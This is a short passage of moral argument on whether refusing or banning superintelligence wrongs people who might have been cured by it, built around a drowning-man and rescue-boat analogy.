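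Refusing to build AI also affects people without their consent. A woman who dies of a disease that AI would have cured never agreed to go without the cure. The usual answer is that failing to help someone is less serious than harming her, so a company that decides not to build superintelligence wrongs nobody. The company didn't give her the disease, and nobody has a right to a cure that may kill everyone else.

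That answer is less convincing for a government that stops other people from building superintelligence. Suppose a man is drowning, and a rescuer on the beach has a boat that might reach him or might explode and kill the crowd. People in the crowd may hold the rescuer back to protect themselves, but they are then preventing a rescue, not just failing to help, and they owe the drowning man the next best rescue they can find. Similarly, a government that bans superintelligence would owe the sick a serious effort to find cures by safer means.
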